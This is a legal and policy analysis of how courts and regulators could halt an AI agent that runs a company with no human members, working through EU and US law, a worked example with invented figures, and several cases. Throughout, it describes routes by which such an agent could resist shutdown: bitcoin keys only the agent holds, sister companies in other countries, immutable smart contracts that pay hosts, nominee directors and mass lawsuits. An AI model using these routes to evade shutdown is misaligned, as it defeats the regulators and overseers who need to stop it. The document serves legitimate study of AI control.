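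It is less clear whether a company with no people in it could rely on the constitution against the state. Bayern and colleagues describe three approaches a court might take. It could hold that any legal entity has the constitutional rights that courts have given to companies, whoever is behind it. It could hold that companies have these rights only because humans act through them, so a company without humans would have none. Or it could treat each right separately, so that the company might keep its protection against expropriation but lose any right to influence elections. The second approach would considerably weaken Ruth's company against the government, but it would matter much less in a dispute with the host, because a claim for breach of contract does not depend on constitutional rights.

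Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that companies pose no special problem here, because the state's power to dissolve a company is already "an off-switch for the corporation". They argue that the difficult cases would arise only if the law recognised an AI as a natural person with a right to keep existing.

Alexander and Simon are right that a company cannot claim a right to life on its AI's behalf. Its objections would concern property and contracts, which a state can override more easily. But their conclusion also covers "AIs associated with corporate persons". They distinguish an off-switch, which suspends a system and stores its weights and state, from a kill-switch, which destroys it. Dissolving the company does neither to the software, so someone still has to get access to the machines running it.

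A company also needs money to use its right to object. American courts generally require a company to appear through a lawyer, and that lawyer must be a human willing to take the case. Bayern suggests keeping a lawyer on retainer, which would deal with the first lawsuit. In a long dispute, the company would have to keep paying, so its ability to contest a shutdown depends on how much of its money it can still access.

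### Who has the duty to stop it

Safety rules for AI usually make the people who build or use a dangerous system responsible for stopping it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does this for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, roughly the firm that develops the system and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name, to design it so that humans can oversee it and interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Article 26 requires the deployer, the person or organisation using the system under its own authority, to assign oversight to humans with the competence, training and authority for it. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk as defined in the act, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use.

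A deployer can be a legal person. Suppose Ruth's company traded in Europe and its agent screened job applicants, a use the act treats as high-risk. The company would be the deployer, so the duty to suspend the agent would fall on an organisation whose decisions the agent makes.

Article 26 requires human overseers, so the company could not comply by letting the agent supervise itself. But the agent would choose the overseer, pay their wages and be able to end their contract. If the agent appointed nobody, the company would be breaking the law, and no human inside it would be responsible for fixing this.

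The provider might still step in, because Article 20 requires a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that it has reason to believe does not comply with the act. This would help if Ruth had bought the agent from a software firm. If she had built the program herself around a rented model and then transferred it to the company, the company might well count as the provider too and hold both sets of duties.

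*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes, in general terms, the assumption behind rules like these. Nobody can jail an AI system, so the law attributes the actions of AI systems to legal persons and expects every legal person to have identifiable humans behind it who will suffer if the rules are broken. A zero-member LLC run by software would be a legal person with no such humans. The gap in the AI Act is therefore quite narrow. The act imposes a duty to stop the system, but it assumes that the deployer can decide independently of the system.

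In the United States the gap is wider, since Perez found no federal or state law written for AI that empowers anyone to halt a running system. Liability rules help a little. Markovic describes a California law, AB 316, in effect since January 2026, that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm on its own. A customer injured by Ruth's agent could therefore still have a claim against the developer. The prospect of such claims might persuade the developer to cut the agent off, but it would not oblige the developer to do so.

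### What an AI could do without a company

Much of this might be possible without a company. The bitcoin-spending programs that first interested Bayern had no company, and Fagan discusses agents that create further agents without human instructions. These agents could take payments, pay for servers and access to other programs, and invest in new capabilities. An AI of this kind would have money and no owner to stop it, and it would outlast whoever launched it.

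LoPucki gives the example of an algorithm that encrypts people's data and demands a ransom. It could commit the crime and collect the bitcoin without a company, but it would have trouble spending the money. To lease a building, open a bank account, make contracts with legitimate businesses, sue, or order goods from Amazon, it would need an identity. A false human identity involves fraud and could always be discovered, and business partners would eventually expect to meet the person. A company would give the algorithm a lawful identity and could send a different human representative to every meeting. LoPucki may overstate the difficulty for an AI whose only goal is to keep running, since it needs little more than a host that accepts cryptocurrency and doesn't check who its customers are.

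The other alternative is a human helper, who could open the bank account, sign the hosting contract and sue the host. In a passage that LoPucki quotes, Bayern argued that his method adds little because autonomous systems can already do a great deal "with a single willing collaborator that is already a legal person". If the helper did whatever the AI recommended, outsiders would see no difference between this arrangement and a company without members.

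LoPucki replies that a company without a human would be more ruthless, harder to deter and easier to copy. Ruthlessness is the least convincing point about shutdown, because a human helper who never looks at what the AI is doing would not restrain it either. Deterrence is more important, because the police can arrest a helper. A helper can also lose interest, die, run off with the money, or change their mind and close the account, even if they have been obedient so far. The ease of copying matters mainly when there are several companies.

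An AI with only cryptocurrency has no owner to stop it, but it also has no legal claim against anyone who stops it. An AI with a human helper can benefit from legal claims through that person, but it depends on them. A company without members would give the AI both independence and legal claims, along with easier access to banks, landlords and suppliers. This advantage is limited because legal claims mostly deter people who care about their legal position. A host that is willing to disconnect the agent in Ruth's company and deal with any dispute afterwards can stop it as quickly as any other agent. The company's bank account and registered address also give the authorities places to start, which an AI with only bitcoin would not have.

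### A company with $600,000

Suppose Ruth's former company has $600,000 and spends $2,000 a day on rent, wages, stock and computing. Without income, it can run for 300 days. It keeps 80 per cent of the money in a bank and the rest in bitcoin, and only the agent has the keys to the bitcoin. If the bank freezes the account, the company still has $120,000, enough to run for 60 days.

Changing one fact at a time shows how much depends on each premise. The amounts below are invented, like the company.

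| What changes | Days the agent can run | What this tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | |
| Ruth is still a member and switches the agent off | 0 | Whether an owner can give the order |
| The founder dies after leaving the company | 300 | Whether the company outlasts its founder |
| A freeze reaches 80 per cent of the money | 60 | Whether the company can reach its money |
| The same freeze, but sales bring in $1,500 a day that the company can still spend | 240 | Whether the company can support itself |
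| The same freeze, and the company spends $1,000 a day on lawyers | 40 | Whether it can afford to contest the shutdown |
| The same freeze, and the host closes the account; restarting elsewhere costs $20,000 | 0 at first, then 50 if it finds a new host | Whether outsiders hesitate, and whether money buys a fresh start |

The company's bank balance makes no difference if it has an owner who wants to stop the agent. Ruth could do it on the first day whether the company had $600,000 or $6 million.

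The founder's death does not change how many days the company's money lasts, provided that the law lets the company continue without members. If the company had to find a new member within 90 days and failed, it would dissolve with $420,000 left. That would pay for another 210 days at the same rate, but the company could lawfully spend it only on closing its affairs. An agent that ignored this restriction could keep paying the host until somebody noticed.

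Income matters more than savings for how long the agent can keep running. If the company spends $2,000 a day and earns $1,500, it loses only $500 a day, so even the $120,000 lasts 240 days. If it earns $2,000 or more, it would never run out of money, and freezing its savings would not stop the agent unless the freeze also covered new income.

Hiring lawyers has the opposite effect because it raises the daily cost to $3,000, which leaves the company 40 days to persuade a court to release the money. If the case takes longer, the company will run out of available money 20 days sooner than if it hadn't contested the freeze.

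The table assumes that the agent keeps the shop open. Most of the $2,000 a day pays for the shop, and perhaps only $200 pays for computing and the use of a model. An agent that shut the shop, dismissed the staff and stopped paying the rent could make the remaining $120,000 last 600 days. The landlord and the staff would have claims against the company but would find the bitcoin hard to collect. The business could therefore survive the freeze for 60 days, but the software might survive much longer.

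The company form let the agent use a bank, but the freeze blocks the $480,000 held there. Bitcoin funds the remaining 60 days, and the agent could have held that without a company. By then, the company helps mainly through its right to object, which costs $1,000 a day.

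## What courts and authorities can order, and what each order stops

Suppose the agent in Ruth's former company starts sending false invoices to thousands of other shops, and the state's attorney general wants to stop it. Freezing the bank account would leave the agent with its bitcoin. Courts and officials have other remedies against the company, the firms it depends on, and property such as servers. Legislators wrote none of these remedies with AI in mind, and several have no direct effect on software.

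The table gives the usual position in the United States, though details vary by state and by statute.

| Remedy | Who can usually ask for it | Notice, and whether an emergency order is possible | What happens to the running software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolution by a court | A member or manager; in some states the attorney general | An ordinary lawsuit, with no quick version | Nothing directly |
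| Dissolution for unpaid fees | The state's filing office acts by itself | Written notice, often with 60 days to pay | Nothing directly |
| Receiver | Owners, creditors or regulators, depending on the statute | Normally a hearing, but a court can act at once in an emergency | The receiver can switch it off, as an owner could |
| Injunction | Anyone with a suitable legal claim, including regulators | Normally a hearing, but a short temporary order can come first | It stops if whoever controls it obeys |
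| Asset freeze | Mainly regulators and prosecutors | Often no advance notice | It runs until unpaid suppliers cut it off |
| Seizure and forfeiture | Police and prosecutors | A judge can approve a seizure without notice; the owner can contest forfeiture later | Copies on the seized machines stop |
| Sanctions | The Treasury, without a court | No advance notice | It loses its American suppliers, if it has any |

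### Ending the company

An outsider may not be able to ask for dissolution, the order that sounds most like a shutdown. Delaware's statute is a useful example because it sets out the remedies in detail, although Ruth would have needed a more permissive state for a company without members. Under the Delaware Code, the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, may dissolve an LLC when it is "not reasonably practicable to carry on the business" in line with the operating agreement. Only a member or manager, or someone acting for one, can apply. A company without members has no member or manager if its software holds no formal office. The test is also a poor fit, since an agent could follow its operating agreement exactly while sending false invoices.

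A Utah provision, since renumbered, also allowed dissolution when the people in control act illegally or fraudulently, but only a member could petition for it. Outsiders may still be able to argue for dissolution. In 2015 the Court of Chancery held in *In re Carlisle Etcetera* that it could dissolve an LLC on general grounds of fairness, at the request of an investor whom the statute did not list among those who may petition. A shop that had only received a false invoice would have a weaker case than an investor.

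The attorney general has a better route, which is to ask the Court of Chancery to cancel an LLC's certificate for "abuse or misuse" of its powers. Under the Delaware Code's *Judicial cancellation of certificate of formation; proceedings* (2021), the court can then appoint someone to wind up the company. Pileggi (2019), in *Delaware A.G. Obtains Cancellation of LLC Certificate of Formation*, reports that the attorney general used this power against several LLCs connected with the classified-advertising website Backpage.com. The companies consented, so the case doesn't show how long a contested cancellation would take. Federal agents had seized the website and taken it offline in April 2018, fourteen months before the companies lost their certificates. The cancellation dealt with what remained of the business.

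A state can also dissolve a company for neglecting its paperwork. According to the Iowa Legislature's *Grounds for administrative dissolution*, the secretary of state may start proceedings against an LLC that is 60 days late with its fees or biennial report, or that has had no registered agent for 60 days. A similar statute reproduced by FindLaw gives the company another 60 days after notice to fix the problem. Under rules like these, at least 120 days would pass between a missed payment and dissolution.

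Delaware waits much longer, but it has an unusual remedy in the meantime. An LLC there owes the state a $400 tax by 1 June each year. Once the tax is three months overdue, the Delaware Code lets the attorney general seek an injunction, on five days' notice, barring the company from doing any business "within the State of Delaware or elsewhere" until it pays. A company that missed the deadline could therefore be banned from trading by early September. While the tax is overdue, the company can defend a lawsuit in Delaware's courts but can't bring one, so it would have trouble suing a host there for cutting off its agent.

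However, an AI agent that can order stock can also pay a $400 tax. The company could get the ban lifted by paying a little over $600, including the late penalty and interest, plus the state's court costs. If it didn't pay for three years, the state would cancel its certificate. The company could still file for revival and pay what it owed, and the law would then treat everything it had done in the meantime as valid. This remedy works against abandoned companies, so it is unlikely to stop one run by an attentive AI.

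### Why dissolution may leave the AI running

Winding up a dissolved company can involve a lot of ordinary trading. The Iowa Legislature's *Winding up* lets a dissolved LLC preserve its business "as a going concern for a reasonable time". An open shop with customers and fresh stock sells for more than a closed one, and the extra money goes to the creditors. If the AI runs the shop, it has to stay in operation during that time.

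The same is true when the state dissolves a company for unpaid fees. Under the *Administrative dissolution* section of the Florida Statutes, the company continues to exist and may wind up its affairs, and its registered agent can still accept legal papers. The state sends the notice of dissolution to the company, and no provision requires the state to send a copy to the company's host.

Finding someone to take over from the software is harder. Delaware's Court of Chancery can appoint a trustee to wind up an LLC that has no manager or members, but the Delaware Code provides for this at the request of a member, a manager, or a member's personal representative or assignee. It does not mention creditors, victims or the attorney general. Once the company's certificate has been cancelled, any creditor, or anyone else with good cause, may ask for a receiver.

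A dissolved company with no humans in it could keep operating through its AI agent while the people most interested in stopping it looked for a way to bring a case. They could still sue over the invoices or ask the court to use its general powers. The attorney general could also seek cancellation and a receiver in the same order. An official who wants dissolution to stop an AI should ask for a person to be put in charge at the same time.

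### Putting someone else in charge

A receiver is a person whom a court appoints to take control of a company's property. This may be the most useful remedy for an AI-run company, because the receiver takes over the founder's role. The receiver can cancel the hosting contract as the customer, as Ruth once could, without needing evidence that the agent is dangerous. The receiver can also read the company's bills and bank statements, which may show whether it has been paying a second host for another copy of the agent.

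If only the agent knows the passwords, the receiver has to persuade the host to reset them, which a court order should achieve, but nobody can reset the keys to the bitcoin. A receiver's usual job is to preserve the value of the business, so one who took over a profitable shop might leave the agent running unless the court ordered otherwise.

An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, leaves the existing management in place. Federal courts can issue a temporary one without notifying the other side if sworn evidence shows that serious harm would occur before the other side could be heard. It lasts up to 14 days, and the court can extend it once for the same period without the other side's agreement. Courts can punish disobedience as contempt, with fines or jail, but a company without members has nobody to jail.

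The injunction also covers the company's employees and others who knowingly help it disobey. If Ruth's old shop assistant has the administrator's password and restarts the agent after hearing about the order, the assistant could go to jail. A federal court can also appoint someone to carry out an act that its judgment requires, at the company's expense. But that person still needs access to the machines, which depends more on the host's cooperation than on the company's.

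### The Ooki DAO case

One court has issued an order addressed to web hosts in a case where nobody defended the software's operator. The operator was a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that uses digital tokens to vote on how to run software on a blockchain. Hunton's *CFTC Wins Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO* explains that the company bZeroX operated a trading program, the bZx Protocol, from 2019 and passed control to the DAO in August 2021. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, sued the DAO for running an illegal trading platform.

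The CFTC couldn't find anyone to accept the legal papers. According to Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment*, it asked permission to deliver them through the help chat box and discussion forum on the DAO's website. The court agreed, treating the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group that has never registered as a company but can be sued as one body. Still, nobody appeared. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* suggested this was because anyone who defended the DAO might have been identified as a member and become personally liable.

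Judge William Orrick therefore decided the case by default on 8 June 2023. Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person* (2023) reports that the court held the DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act and so could be liable for breaking it. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California imposed a $643,542 penalty, permanently banned the DAO from trading and from registering with the CFTC, and ordered it to remove the web pages that offered its services in the United States.

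The judgment also covered every American web host and domain registrar (a firm that registers web addresses) that worked for the DAO and knew of the judgment. These firms had to take down the pages within their control, keep the related documents, and tell the CFTC about any other website the DAO operated. The judge did not need to know who the firms were when he signed the judgment.

The CFTC's *Release Number 8715-23* (2023) accurately described the result as an order to shut down the DAO's website. The trading program ran on Ethereum, a blockchain maintained by a network of independent computers, and the judgment did not order the people running those computers to do anything. Someone who knew how to use the program without the website could presumably have kept using it.

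Blockworks reported after the judgment that no member had been held personally liable, though the CFTC could still pursue individuals. It is unclear whether anyone paid the penalty. The decision is a weak precedent because nobody argued the other side. In another case, a host might object that it was never a party to the lawsuit and was not helping its customer break the law.

For Ruth's company, the order to the hosts is more relevant than the ruling that a DAO is a "person", because the order did not depend on the DAO's cooperation. Ruth's company is an LLC, so the statute already says that it can be sued, and papers can be served on its registered agent rather than through a chat box. Ooki DAO had human token holders, so the case does not show how a court would treat an organisation with no people in it.

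### Whether orders to suppliers are the fastest

Going after a supplier can be the quickest way to stop an AI-run company, depending on the supplier.

If a judge signed a temporary order at noon and the host obeyed it, Ruth's agent could be off the same afternoon. The shutdown would not depend on the company's cooperation or the agent's response. A developer that serves the model from its own computers could similarly stop the agent if ordered to. The Commerce Department's order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models from every customer, including any that had no human in charge.

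A domain registrar can take away the company's web address, which would cut off its online shop and perhaps its email. The agent would keep running and could register another name elsewhere. If the harm depends on a public website, losing the address may stop it for a while, but this would do little about an agent that trades through other companies' platforms.

An order to a bank takes even longer to stop the software, because freezing the company's accounts has no effect on it until bills go unpaid. The company with $600,000 could run for another 60 days on its bitcoin, and a host that billed monthly might not notice anything wrong for weeks. Regulators can often get a freeze without warning the company, which gives it less chance to move its money first. Private creditors have a harder time. In *Grupo Mexicano* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that a federal court generally can't freeze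 a defendant's assets just to secure a debt claim that the plaintiff hasn't yet won.

Authorities also need to know whom to order, and finding the hosting provider could take longer than getting the order. The attorney general may have the false invoices but not know which provider the AI agent uses. The company's register entry leads only to its registered agent, who may know nothing about its computers.

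An order to one host is also the easiest to get around, because the company can rent another machine and start again if a copy of the AI survives. Appointing a receiver takes longer, but the receiver can cancel every account the company holds and stop it from opening new ones. In an urgent case, it would make sense for a court to issue a temporary order to the host and then appoint a receiver before that order expires. This would still miss any copy that the company doesn't pay for and has no record of.

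### Proceeding against things

If nobody knows who owns a machine, the government can sometimes bring a case against the machine itself, called an action *in rem* (against a thing). It lets a court decide what happens to an object when its owner is absent or unknown, and the decision binds everyone with an interest in the object. Alexander and colleagues cite *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) and a 1941 case against packages of "Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness", and explain that the law was not treating the wine or the powders as persons.

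A company without members would gain little by being hard to identify, because prosecutors could proceed against property itself, such as a server or a balance at a cryptocurrency exchange. Anyone who wanted the property back would have to come forward. Prosecutors would need a statute that allows forfeiture, usually because the property was involved in a crime, and the property would have to be within the court's jurisdiction. False invoices would probably give them a basis for forfeiture, but they could not take property merely because an AI was unsettling or had no owner.

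Seizure comes before forfeiture and can be much quicker. A judge can issue a warrant without telling the owner, and the agents who carry it out can unplug the server the same day. The owner is notified afterwards and can contest the permanent loss of the property. Seizure would work well for a computer in the back room of a shop. It makes less sense in a data centre, where the same machines may serve hundreds of other customers, and an order to the host would stop the software there with less damage. In either case, copies on other machines would keep running.

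Forfeiting the legal rights in a program would achieve even less, because the government might own the copyright in the agent's code while the agent kept running.

### Software that nobody could unplug

Officials can impose sanctions without going to court. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of sanctioned parties, and Americans must stop dealing with them. An American company with no owner would be hard to sanction this way unless a foreigner had an interest in its property.

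In August 2022 OFAC put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list. Tornado Cash is a "mixer", a program that pools many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily connect a deposit with a withdrawal. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. It consists largely of smart contracts, which are programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain that run automatically when a user sends them a transaction. The developers could originally change the contracts that held the pools, but in 2020 they permanently gave up that power in a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody could alter or remove those contracts.

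Six users of the mixer sued, lost in the district court, and won on appeal in November 2024. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Willett (2024) wrote for the Fifth Circuit that OFAC could block only property, which has to be something a person can own. Nobody could own the unchangeable contracts, because nobody could control them or keep anyone else from using them.

OFAC had pointed to its own regulations, which define property to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". The court held that an unchangeable smart contract is neither a contract nor a service. An agreement needs two parties, and here there was only a user and some code. A service involves human effort, and the court saw the code as more like a tool.

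The district court had compared the program to a vending machine. The Fifth Circuit replied that a vending machine has an owner who can restock it, move it or unplug it, whereas the developers of Tornado Cash "cannot 'unplug' the immutable smart contracts", and that the Treasury would be just as powerless. By then the sanctions had been in force for more than two years, but the contracts had kept operating and even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money.

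The ruling concerned only the meaning of "property" in one sanctions statute. The court expressly left open whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that OFAC could sanction, and it distinguished the pools from other Tornado Cash programs that the developers could still change or disconnect. It also pointed out that Congress could rewrite the statute.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) told the trial court that the department had removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision* explains that the Treasury said it had used its discretion and did not concede that the Fifth Circuit's ruling required the removal. The plaintiffs suspected that the Treasury wanted to be able to list Tornado Cash again. *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions* (Keely, 2025)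 reports that a Texas federal judge then permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing the old sanctions.

A Florida court had reached the opposite conclusion in 2023 and upheld the sanctions. In July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit vacated that decision and ordered the case dismissed, according to CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal*. The sanctions had already been lifted by then, so the order does not mean the Eleventh Circuit agreed with the Fifth Circuit.

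Ruth's agent is much closer to the vending machine. It runs on computers that a host can turn off. The company owns or licenses the program, so the argument that nobody can own it would not exempt the agent from a sanctions order. A large AI model also needs far more computing power than a smart contract can practically provide, so the AI itself could not run on a blockchain as the mixer did.

An AI-run company could protect its income from the authorities by moving its bitcoin's value into another cryptocurrency and locking it in an unchangeable smart contract that paid a fixed sum each month to whichever host was running the agent. No bank could freeze the payments and no receiver could cancel them, but a court could still order a host not to run the agent.

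### How much the Constitution would slow things down

American companies have had constitutional protection since the nineteenth century, and two parts of it affect a shutdown. The government must give a company due process before depriving it of property, which normally means notice and a chance to be heard. The government also needs a warrant for most searches and seizures on business premises. It is uncertain whether a company with no people in it has the same rights, but a cautious official would assume it does.

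Neither protection guarantees a hearing before an urgent halt, and when the danger is immediate, the hearing can come afterwards. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out the usual test for how much procedure due process requires. Courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far a better procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including any harm from delay.

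The best-known example of officials being allowed to act before a hearing is *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908). City officials wanted to destroy 47 barrels of poultry that they said had gone bad, and the company argued that it was entitled to a hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed, because rotten food is dangerous and the company could sue afterwards if the officials were wrong. In 1981 the court applied similar reasoning to a federal law that lets inspectors halt a mining operation immediately when it threatens public safety.

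An AI causing serious harm would fit these cases well, and the company's loss would often be easier to repair than the destruction of poultry, because a host can suspend an agent and keep its files. A mistaken halt might cost the company only some sales. An order to delete the only copy would need stronger justification.

In a real emergency, then, the Constitution might delay a shutdown by only hours, the time it takes to write down the evidence and find a judge. A temporary federal order lasts at most 28 days unless the company agrees to more. To keep the AI off for longer, the government has to show at a hearing before the order runs out that it will probably win. A final judgment can take far longer, which favours whichever side has the temporary order. The Ooki case took nearly nine months even though nobody defended it. The Tornado Cash users waited more than two years for their appeal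 to succeed, and the sanctions applied while they waited.

The more serious obstacle is finding a legal ground for an order. North American Cold Storage lost because an ordinance already allowed the city to destroy rotten food, and the mine inspectors also had a statute. Perez found that no US law written for AI gives anyone comparable power over a running system. The attorney general in Ruth's state could rely on fraud law because the agent sent false invoices. But if the agent had not yet broken any law, a court might have no claim on which to base an order, even if experts believed the agent was about to do something dangerous and the court was willing to act quickly.

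A company whose agent is off also has trouble using its rights. The lawyer Bayern suggests keeping on retainer could ask the judge to lift the order, but if the judge proposed a compromise, nobody at the company could accept it.

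## Many companies in many jurisdictions

While the attorney general prepares a case against Ruth's former company, its agent could form another. The new company could rent its own computers, run a copy of the same software and take over the customers. In 2018 LoPucki found that some jurisdictions would form a company within an hour, and that some charged as little as $70. If an AI ran one company in each of three countries, dissolving one and seizing the assets of another would not affect the third.

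LoPucki also argued that governments would find it nearly impossible to prevent such companies. He claimed that software can lawfully control most kinds of company, that companies can easily move from one country's law to another's, that governments don't know who controls the companies they register, and that competition for registration fees discourages them from tightening the rules.

### Software in control of almost any company

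LoPucki doubted Bayern's reading of the statutes on LLCs without members, but he accepted the variant in which two companies own each other. He argued that this variant would also work for other types of company.

Bayern had thought an autonomous corporation impossible because corporation statutes require a board of human directors. LoPucki replied that in Delaware the board requirement is only a default, which a corporation's founding certificate can change. He tested this by forming BA 230 Corporation, with a certificate under which it had no board and was managed by BA 230 LLC. Delaware's Secretary of State accepted the filing. This is weaker evidence that the arrangement is valid than a court decision would be, because a filing office doesn't normally rule on validity.

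He then examined eight jurisdictions outside the United States, choosing the common company type in each that was most open to being run by software. All eight required a company to have members or shareholders, but those could be other companies. The table shows his findings on human involvement and on moving a company into or out of each jurisdiction.

| Jurisdiction and company type | Humans required | Ways to move in or out |
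|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | None | Sale of assets, merger or conversion |
| Ras Al Khaimah (UAE) offshore company | None | Sale of assets |
| UK company | One director | Sale of assets; merger with companies from certain countries; conversion in only |
| Chinese LLC | One director and one supervisor | None |
| German GmbH | One director | Sale of assets; merger or conversion with certain countries |
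| Japanese LLC | One representative | None |
| Indian LLP | Two designated partners | Sale of assets; merger or conversion in two steps |
| Swiss LLC | One managing director | Sale of assets or merger; conversion out only |

Six of the eight therefore required at least one human. LoPucki thought that outside Switzerland and China these people were there to be held accountable rather than to exercise judgment. The designated partners of an Indian LLP, for example, have to file its documents and are liable for its penalties, but the statute does not require them to run the business. Software could hire such people and tell them what to do.

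### Human owners in name only

Company owners can already hire directors who do what they are told. LoPucki quotes a sample contract under which a "nominee director" acts only on the shareholder's written instructions and resigns within seven days of being asked. Records from offshore tax havens listed two people as directors of more than 4,000 companies each. The law almost everywhere requires directors to use their own judgment about the company's interests, but LoPucki found that directors commonly followed instructions instead.

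An AI could therefore do without a zero-member LLC. A company with a compliant human shareholder and director satisfies any rule that only requires a member or a human on the board, and it looks to a bank like any other small business.

The drawback of using a nominee is that they may disobey or go to the police. A court could also order a shareholder who still has an owner's legal powers to use them to switch off the software. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that under Australian law every director is an "officer" of the company, and that officers can face personal consequences when the company breaks the law. British law also has rules for a "shadow director", someone whose instructions the real directors usually follow. But the definition covers only "a person", so an AI giving such instructions would fall outside it.

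### Moving to another country's law

Under the internal affairs doctrine, a company that changes its place of registration also changes the law that governs it. American courts have held that only the state that created a company can dissolve it. A company that expects legal trouble can therefore merge into a foreign company, convert into one, or sell its assets to a new company elsewhere and then dissolve. Delaware and Nevada let a foreign company register there while keeping its existing registration, so it can already be established in a second jurisdiction if the first becomes hostile.

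Six of the eight jurisdictions in LoPucki's survey allowed companies to move both in and out by at least one method. The survey is several years old, and the United Kingdom has since left the European Union, whose rules provided some of the methods available there.

None of these methods requires a company to move its machines or staff, which makes changing jurisdiction cheap but limits what the company gains. If Ruth's former company became a Cayman Islands company, a Delaware court could no longer dissolve it, but the shop would still be in Wilmington and the police could still seize the computer in the back room. LoPucki accepts that governments keep power over assets and operations within their borders.

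He also suggests that an AI could hedge by setting up companies in several jurisdictions. If ten jurisdictions were each 90 per cent likely to ban AI-run companies, an AI with a company in all ten would keep one on average. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance of at least one company surviving would be 65 per cent. Governments often copy one another's laws or act under the same international pressure, which would make it more likely that all ten banned them.

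### Who controls a company, and who wants to know

When LoPucki wrote, most American states registered companies without asking who owned them, so they could not tell the police who the owners were. Shell companies had bought about three-quarters of the Los Angeles homes sold for more than $5 million over the previous three years. The United States and 36 other members of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering, had agreed that authorities should be able to find out who owns and controls a company. A bill to begin meeting that commitment had been before Congress for nine years, and LoPucki reported that it had little chance of passing.

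A disclosure rule would force an AI-run company to either admit it had no human controller or name a false one. LoPucki reports that front men for criminal businesses usually confess when investigators confront them.

He was too pessimistic about Congress, which passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, requiring many companies to report their owners. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the requirement applies only to foreign companies that register to do business there. A Cayman Islands company run by an AI might therefore have to report its owners when it registers in Delaware, while a company formed in Delaware would not.

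LoPucki blames competition between governments for this kind of retreat. Registration fees and company taxes brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s. A state has an incentive to register even a troublesome company, because it collects the fee while most of the harm may occur elsewhere, and if it refuses, the company registers in another state.

Defenders of the states' role also describe this competition. The plaintiffs in a Texas lawsuit against the Corporate Transparency Act argued that supervising companies had always been the states' job and that the states "have competed amongst themselves" to do it, according to the complaint in *Garland v TTCS No 24A653 Respondents Appendix* (2025). In *Your Software Could Have More Rights Than You*, Yampolskiy (2019) concluded, like LoPucki, that excluding AIs would mean changing company law in many jurisdictions and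 was therefore unlikely.

Recent events support both sides. Delaware is considering a bill for companies with AI managers, and PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) reports that President Javier Milei has sent the Argentine Senate a draft law that would create a category for AI-operated businesses. But at least four American states have prohibited AI personhood. These bans wouldn't stop an ordinary company from letting software run it, but they show that states will sometimes act alone. Competition between jurisdictions makes regulation harder to pass and easier to abandon, but LoPucki's "virtually impossible" is too strong.

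### Thousands of M-corps

Erik Hoel, of Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, update this argument for more capable systems in *The Rights Monster* (2026). They argue that almost any legal rights for AI would lead to demands for more, until humans lost control. They regard machine-run companies, which they call M-corps, as a shortcut to that result. In his summary of the paper, *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), Hoel points out that an AI running a company would in effect inherit the company's rights, including the right to spend money on elections.

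Markovic's scenario begins with thousands of M-corps registered in the Marshall Islands, which already lets DAOs register, and trading in the United States or the European Union. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group files court challenges all at once, moves any assets within the regulator's reach to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one user pretends to be many, except that here each false identity is a real company with the right to sue.

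The scenario exposes a weakness in the argument that companies come with an off-switch. Alexander and Simon base this argument on governments' power to dissolve "the corporations they create", but an American regulator cannot dissolve a company created under Marshall Islands law. It would have to persuade the Marshall Islands government to do so, or target something other than the company's legal existence.

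Filing hundreds of lawsuits at once would be harder than the scenario suggests. The companies would need human lawyers in an American court, and software can't copy lawyers as it copies itself. If 1,000 companies each spent $10,000 on a challenge, the total would be $10 million. Courts can also combine cases that raise the same question, and a ruling against one company would be a strong precedent against an identical sister company. A foreign company doing business in an American state usually has to register there, pay a fee and name a registered agent before it can sue in that state's courts.

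### Nobody to imprison

Hoel and Aguirre argue that fines and dissolution are the only penalties an M-corp faces. They assume only that the AI pursues profit and obeys the law when breaking it would be less profitable, so the AI need not be malicious for their argument to apply.

Suppose a company can make $100,000 by breaking a rule, and a regulator has a 20 per cent chance of catching it. A fine deters the company only if it exceeds $500,000, since 20 per cent of $500,000 is $100,000. A fine of $600,000 would make the expected loss $120,000. But if the company has only $200,000, it cannot lose more than that. Its expected loss is then $40,000, and breaking the rule is profitable however large the fine is.

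Economists and lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay what a court orders it to pay. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) raises a similar problem with making a self-driving car a legal person. After an accident, the manufacturer could say that the car should pay, but holding the car liable would be "an empty formality" if it owned nothing.

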